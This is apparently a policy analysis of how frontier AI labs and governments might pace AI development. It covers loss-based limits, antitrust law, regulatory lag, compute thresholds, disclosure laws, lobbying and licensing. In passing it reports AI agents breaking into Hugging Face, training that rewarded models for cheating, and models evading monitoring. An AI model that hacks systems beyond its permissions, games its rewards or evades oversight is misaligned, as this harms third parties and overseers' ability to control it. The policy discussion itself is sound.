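GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 was far more capable. It also beat GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses too, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. A limit on loss alone would therefore still allow large gains in capability. But these examples come from 2024 and 2025, when RL produced most of OpenAI's progress. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, so a limit on loss would probably restrain today's labs more than it would have restrained those of two years ago.

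Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can change its score without changing what its model can do, for example by adjusting the training process or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures unless a company sabotages its own score. An evaluator inside the company would have a good chance of noticing the sabotage.

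The third objection is the most serious because it implies that a limit could make AI more dangerous. A lab that has reached the limit would put more effort into RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. OpenAI partly blamed the Hugging Face attack on training that had rewarded cheating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a related problem from Anthropic's article, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and progress would then jump as soon as they lifted the limit.

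Pachocki had foreseen some of this and proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. The two scientists therefore disagree less about the aim than about how heavily to rely on loss. Neither named a number at which his own company would stop.

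Other proposals would limit research resources instead of the resulting models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. Deciding which work counts is difficult, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel capability research as safety or product development. Such a cap would also slow the search for better training methods, which a limit on loss would not. It would have to be strict, since moderate cuts in research gain little time in Gan's model.

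A cap on the size of each training run would work less well. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable. Better methods let a lab advance without larger runs, so a cap would also have to cover the computing power used for experiments.

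### Which agreements antitrust law allows

Even if the labs agreed on a measure, a joint promise to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide customers as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

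| Type of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research or reports of past incidents | Low | Everyone can use it, and it says little about future products |
| Agreeing on a safety test or standard | Usually low | Standards often help buyers, but companies can also use them to exclude rivals |
| Privately exchanging release dates, prices or details of unreleased models | Considerable | Rivals can use the information to avoid competing |
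| Agreeing to delay releases or limit research | High | A court may see it as a limit on output or innovation |

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition was dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down would have to make a similar argument.

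Agreements about research can be illegal as well. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. Although the car makers had delayed a technology that protected the public and AI labs would be delaying one that may endanger the public, the legal question would still be whether competitors had agreed to hold back innovation.

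A meeting at the White House does not remove the antitrust risk. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that informal approval from officials did not protect oil companies that had acted together to raise prices. The September accord probably carries little antitrust risk, but only because it covers controls and audits and leaves each company free to choose its own speed. OpenAI and Anthropic also reduced their risk by publishing their loss curves instead of exchanging them privately.

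The 1984 law that reduced antitrust risk for research consortia such as MCC would not help much, because it excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and pacing requires such restrictions. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop private lawsuits.

Congress could exempt agreements to slow AI development from antitrust law, as it has done for narrower purposes. In the Defense Production Act, it gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. Hospital suppliers worked together under such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2015 law, Congress also protected companies that share information about cyberattacks. An exemption for slowing AI development could work the same way if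 it covered only specified safety limits, required an official to approve them, and excluded agreements about prices or customers.

Alternatively, the government could set the limit itself, so that labs would not need to agree on one. Competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. In November Amodei proposed five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily.

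### Who would gain from slowing down

Sceptics suspect that leading companies want to slow down to protect their position. Anthropic led one of the main public rankings when Amodei wrote his essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He promised that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

A limit on the rate of progress preserves a leader's advantage, while a ceiling lets rivals catch up. Suppose one lab scores 60 on some scale, its rival scores 57, and both gain two points a month. A rule that allows each lab one point a month would keep the leader three points ahead for as long as the rule lasted. A ceiling of 62 would stop the leader after one month, and the rival would catch up six weeks later. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, and Pachocki proposed a ceiling when OpenAI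 was second. This is only weak evidence of self-interest, because each proposal also has a safety rationale and nobody can yet say which company is ahead on loss. Regulators could reduce the suspicion by choosing a ceiling, or by letting companies that are behind move faster.

Some critics also object to companies setting their own limits at all. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. Supporters reply that the government was unwilling to impose limits in September and that voluntary steps can be ready sooner than a law. Amodei has also asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab. His request answers the charge that Anthropic wants to avoid regulation better than the charge that it wants to shape it, because a company that writes the first draft of a rule can influence what people later consider reasonable.

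The commitments also bind very few developers. No Chinese company or smaller Western developer signed the accord. If only the leading American companies slowed down, others would gradually catch up, and theft would help them do it faster. Amodei proposes combining restrictions on chip exports to China with negotiations, and he welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. An American lead lets the companies slow down alone for a while, but only until others catch up.

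Some critics think the plan is too timid. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until the labs agreed on rules. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

### The pace since September

None of this had visibly slowed the labs by early December. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2.

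Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and two months later, in November, the company had a considerably stronger model. Anthropic broke no promise by building it, since the company had committed to evaluators but never to slowing down on its own. Amodei had also warned that progress would still seem fast. But the model shows how little his appeal changed the incentives he described.

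Nobody can say what the labs would have done without the essay and the accord. They had planned many of the autumn's models months earlier, and three months is a short time to negotiate anything. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the accord, but it cited its own test results. The case is also unusual because the Hugging Face attack had just alarmed every lab and the president opposed slowing down. Labs might cooperate less after a quieter year, or more under a government that supported slowing down.

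The companies began with audits, access and disclosure, which meant giving up some secrecy and convenience, and left out limits on speed, which could lose them customers. Their safety policies had developed in much the same order. That order is more informative than the lack of a slowdown. A better test of whether rivals can slow down together will come when one company has a model that crosses a proposed limit and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

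## Why regulators fall behind

Governments could impose the limits on the pace of development that AI labs have not agreed on among themselves, but so far AI laws have tended to arrive late or miss the models that cause the most concern. Competition between companies is one reason, though lawmakers also struggled to keep up with earlier technologies that nobody was racing to build.

### The pacing problem before AI

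Legal scholars call the gap between a technology and the law that governs it the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert used the term in the subtitle of their 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. David Collingridge had described its main cause in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

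American email law fell behind technology for reasons other than competition. In 1986 Congress required the government to get a warrant for recent messages on a server, but not for those more than 180 days old. Storage was expensive then, so lawmakers assumed that people had abandoned messages they left there that long. Twenty years later, millions of people kept all their email online, and the rule was still in force. Several technology companies lobbied Congress to change it.

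The rules for genetic engineering came much faster. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules in June 1976, before any company sold a product made this way. The NIH funded much of the research, so it could require grant recipients to follow the rules. ARPA could have set similar conditions for AI research in the 1970s, but today's AI labs pay for their own research.

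Competition among AI developers can leave regulators further behind. It speeds up the technology and gives companies a reason to hide information. Competing companies also draw experts away from government and pay for lobbying.

### Seven years for one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its postponed duties for high-risk uses will not apply until August 2028.

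| Date | EU AI Act | AI models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | ChatGPT is six days old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators settle the main terms | GPT-4 is nine months old |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | OpenAI releases its first reasoning model a month later |
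| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties begin | |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for a model that could be used for almost anything. Lawmakers had to add those rules after ChatGPT appeared. This is a typical case of the pacing problem, and it did not require lobbying by any company.

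The postponement came partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would follow to comply, a delay that could have happened without competition among AI developers. But the Commission also presented the change as part of a drive to make European business more competitive. The postponement mostly affects companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier developers, began on time.

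Lawmakers can also move quickly. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. California introduced, passed and signed its frontier AI law, SB 53, within 2025. In mid-2026, the sponsors of one proposal in Congress turned part of a discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks. Getting such bills to a vote is harder. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so its slowness on AI doesn't require an AI-specific explanation.

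AI changes an unusual amount in the time it ordinarily takes to pass a law. Amodei, whose own company is one of the reasons for that speed, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He thought even the new measures of 2026 were at least a year behind.

### Compute thresholds

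A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

| Law | Threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | All computing meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data |
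| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | Training operations; the Act also covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of a covered model |

The description of California's method comes from Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

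A fixed threshold covers less each year as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The computing needed to match a model that once took 10^26 operations therefore falls quickly:

- **After one year:** 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25
- **After two years:** 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

A new model with the same abilities would fall outside California's law almost immediately and below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

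A fixed threshold might be enough if lawmakers only want to watch the most advanced models, since growing budgets could keep those models above it. But to keep catching models with a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its previous level every year.

The threshold of 10^26 operations no longer reliably catches even the most advanced models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows pretraining, which California also counts, so different counting methods do not explain the result.

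SB 53 does not require a company to publish a safety report for a model below the threshold or to report incidents involving it. Anthropic remains subject to the law if it has trained or begun to train even one model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's.

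Outsiders cannot tell which Claude models used more than 10^26 operations in training, because Anthropic has not published a list. One commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above that threshold and that several Opus models are below it. Kaplan says public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers, and many models do better when they have longer to reason.

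Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Some laws are easier to update than others. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to pass them. Goodwin (2025) lists the criteria for these recommendations, which include whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and can apply the strictest duties to a model below it.

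Training compute thresholds would become outdated even without competition, because researchers would still find better methods. Competition probably brings those methods sooner. It also gives labs a reason to keep their training compute secret, so lawmakers have to set thresholds without knowing which models they will cover.

### What companies have to report

Disclosure laws are partly an answer to the pacing problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may fix bad rules in place and acting late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure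 laws.

Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer in California must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months, according to Mayer Brown (2025). At the pace of late 2026, developers can release and replace a generation of models between two summaries.

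In SB 53's first big test, California said that a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before an incident counts as critical, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A federal draft published in June 2026 dropped that requirement. A law designed to gather evidence should cover near misses, because they are often the best warning a regulator will get.

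California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September after a series of incidents involving its AI models (CBS News (2026), *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The same month, the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53, the state's AI safety law, by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation was based on OpenAI's own commitments, and the state's rules are only as strict as the document each company writes.

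European officials have more power, at least in law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Britain's AISI has skilled testers but no comparable legal powers, so it depends on companies for access.

### Staff and budgets

Even a regulator with strong powers needs staff who can understand what developers tell it. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. For 2026, Congress set aside up to $10 million to expand it. Anthropic took in that much roughly every 80 minutes in the third quarter. METR, a non-profit, raised commitments worth seven times that $10 million in six months. Britain has spent far more on its AI Security Institute (AISI), about £66 million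 a year.

Governments also cannot match the labs' pay. Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The labs pay this much partly because they compete for the same researchers, and that competition makes it harder for regulators to hire.

People also move between these organisations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of the thirteen writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves spread expertise in both directions but make it harder to find experts with no tie to a lab.

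A regulator may still need only a manageable number of staff. Suppose five labs each submit six models a year, and each review occupies one team for 20 business days, the period in the EU's code of practice. That is 600 team-days, or about three full-time teams. In practice the regulator would need more, because rivals often release models within days of each other and new tests take time to design. But a rich country can afford them. Regulators are short of staff because of political choices as well as the salaries labs pay.

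### Money and lobbying

AI companies, executives and investors funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation in the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wanted one national framework in place of state laws, and it targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, early on. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

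Competing AI developers therefore funded some of the campaign for regulation, though they gave it less than they gave the campaign against it. A single dominant company might have had no rival willing to fund the opposing campaign.

The effect of the money is unclear. The committees that wanted to override state laws had much more money than their opponents early on, yet none of the main frontier AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The Hugging Face attack and other incidents may have influenced politicians more than donations did.

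The evidence of influence is clearer in California. SB 1047 would have required developers to report some cases of a model acting on its own in ways that made severe harm more likely. Several AI companies opposed it, and Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress intervened. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), states then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy.

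Industry groups also opposed SB 53 unless its author amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and its author, Scott Wiener, thinks that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. Lawmakers had the broader text two years before the attack, so a failure to foresee the problem does not explain why they fell behind in this case.

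Companies' positions can change quickly. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after an attack by its agents, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This fits the race models, in which companies may welcome rules that also bind their rivals. But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and its president was a major donor to a group fighting state laws.

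Support for regulation can also hide disagreement about how strong it should be. In his essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. A few months later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Hashim's reading is open to dispute, since a company may draft a modest bill because it expects a stronger one to fail. Still, lawmakers who lack their own experts depend more on drafts from the companies they want to regulate.

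### Whether rules would help China

The most common argument against American AI rules is that they would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. If China then built the most powerful AI first, the world might be no safer, and the United States would have lost military and economic power. This argument is stronger against some rules than others.

Suppose American labs lead by six months, and a new law requires one month of testing before each release. Researchers can work on the next model during the tests, so every release comes one month later than it would have. The lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If a law instead halved the speed of American research while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after a year.

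The argument is therefore a serious objection to a national limit on speed, but a much weaker one to testing or disclosure. It supports strict security rules, because a stolen model could wipe out a lead overnight. Amodei accepts part of the argument, so he wants chip export controls alongside limits on speed.

Chinese companies are regulated too. They must submit public chatbots to a security assessment and register them with the authorities. Much of this process concerns political content, so it is poor evidence that Chinese labs are careful about catastrophic risks. But it shows that a country can require approval before release and still have companies close to the frontier.

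Similar worries arise between allies. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding EU rules for the most general models, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. In May of that year, Sam Altman had said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with its rules, but he withdrew the remark within days. International AI meetings have since shifted their focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

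American states have behaved differently. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he had their location in mind. But he signed SB 53 a year later, and New York and Illinois copied much of it instead of offering laxer rules. These laws cost companies little, and a lab that moved to another state would still want customers in California. A licensing system might give companies a stronger reason to leave.

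### States against Congress

Much of the American debate since 2025 has been about who should regulate AI, which has left less time to decide how. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and tied the ban to federal money for broadband (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

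The next attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that combined new duties for labs with a three-year limit on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the limit on states was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. The conservative congressman Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

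There is a reasonable case for a single national law, because companies would not have to follow many sets of rules and a federal agency can see classified information about threats. But a law that overrides state laws before the federal government has built a working regulator could leave nobody overseeing AI developers.

In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally have left states free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

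The president's position also shifted. In June the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By December a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Bullock traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. This fits the pattern Collingridge described, in which governments act once the danger is visible.

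### The three bills of December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
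| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
| Limits on speed | None | None | CAISI could require them |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The sponsors describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,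 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

The bill's weakest point is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a lab could by then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 7 × 10^24 operations. Evaluators could start sooner if Congress funded CAISI to hire them before the duties began.

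### Licensing and government evaluators

In a race, a large advantage of licensing, as in the MONITOR Act, is that a lab's domestic rivals have to wait for approval too. The regulator can also act without first proving that a model is dangerous.

The value of a licence depends on the tests behind it. Commenting on OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that a testing requirement would work only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It added that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

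Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to maintain their quality. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world results, according to Capitol Releases. However, New York's licensed garages passed more cars when they had more rivals, which suggests that competition could make verifiers more lenient. A regulator could instead assign verifiers to labs and pay them from a common fee.

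A licence to release a model also does not cover its use inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before internal use as well. Unlike METR, they would not need the company's permission to stay.

The greatest danger of licensing may be political, because a government that issues licences could put far more pressure on a lab that displeased it than the Pentagon put on Anthropic. Amodei's proposal would let officials block a model only over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, and would include protections against favouritism. For such limits to work, companies would need a quick appeal to a court, because a company could lose its place in the market if its model were wrongly delayed by even a few months.

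### Company size or measured capability

If training compute is becoming a poor guide, lawmakers can choose another trigger, and company size is the simplest. The federal draft of June 2026 covered frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and put heavier duties on those above $500 million, the same threshold SB 53 uses for its heavier duties. Accountants already check revenue, and better training methods do not make it a less useful measure.

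But a revenue threshold can miss a lab that doesn't have customers yet. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, when it reportedly took in about $28 million, so even the lower threshold would have missed the company. A spending threshold would have worked better, since OpenAI reportedly lost about $540 million that year. It would also cover the experiments and internal models that a rule about single products leaves out.

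Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. A rule could apply to any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, however it was trained. But someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies, and the tests are getting less reliable. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Different measures of progress can also disagree. In 2026, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has sped up more than improvement on measures of what its models can do.

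In his essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for models "above a threshold of compute" but did not give a number. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded most of the Claude models his company released in 2026.

Spending and test results work better together as triggers for regulation. A regulator can use spending to determine which companies must test their models, and the results to determine which safeguards each model needs. The regulator could then update the tests every few months without asking the legislature for a new law. A single efficient training run wouldn't take a company outside the rules, because its spending would change too slowly.

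### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Critics of AI regulation warn that it will entrench the companies that already lead. A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small firm, and large firms have lawyers who can help write the rules. European privacy law provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology providers shortly after the law took effect in 2018. They tended to drop smaller providers, and the market became about 17 percent more concentrated.

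The usual reply is that frontier AI laws don't apply to small companies, since a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model falls far below every threshold. For a $1 billion model, $10 million of testing would add 1 percent to the cost, and the price of chips and electricity already keeps most rivals out. Rules can also help a smaller lab, because business customers may trust an unknown company more if a regulator has checked its model.

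This reply is convincing for disclosure and testing but less so for licensing, where a new lab might wait longer than established companies that know how to prepare an application. Licensing is a particular problem for open-weight developers, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. If it pushed them out of the market, the leading labs would no longer face the competitors that do most to hold down their prices.

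In some race models, though, fewer companies make a catastrophe less likely. A government that accepted this reasoning might see a more concentrated industry as a benefit of regulation. It would then have to regulate two or three very powerful companies, each aware that the country had few alternatives.
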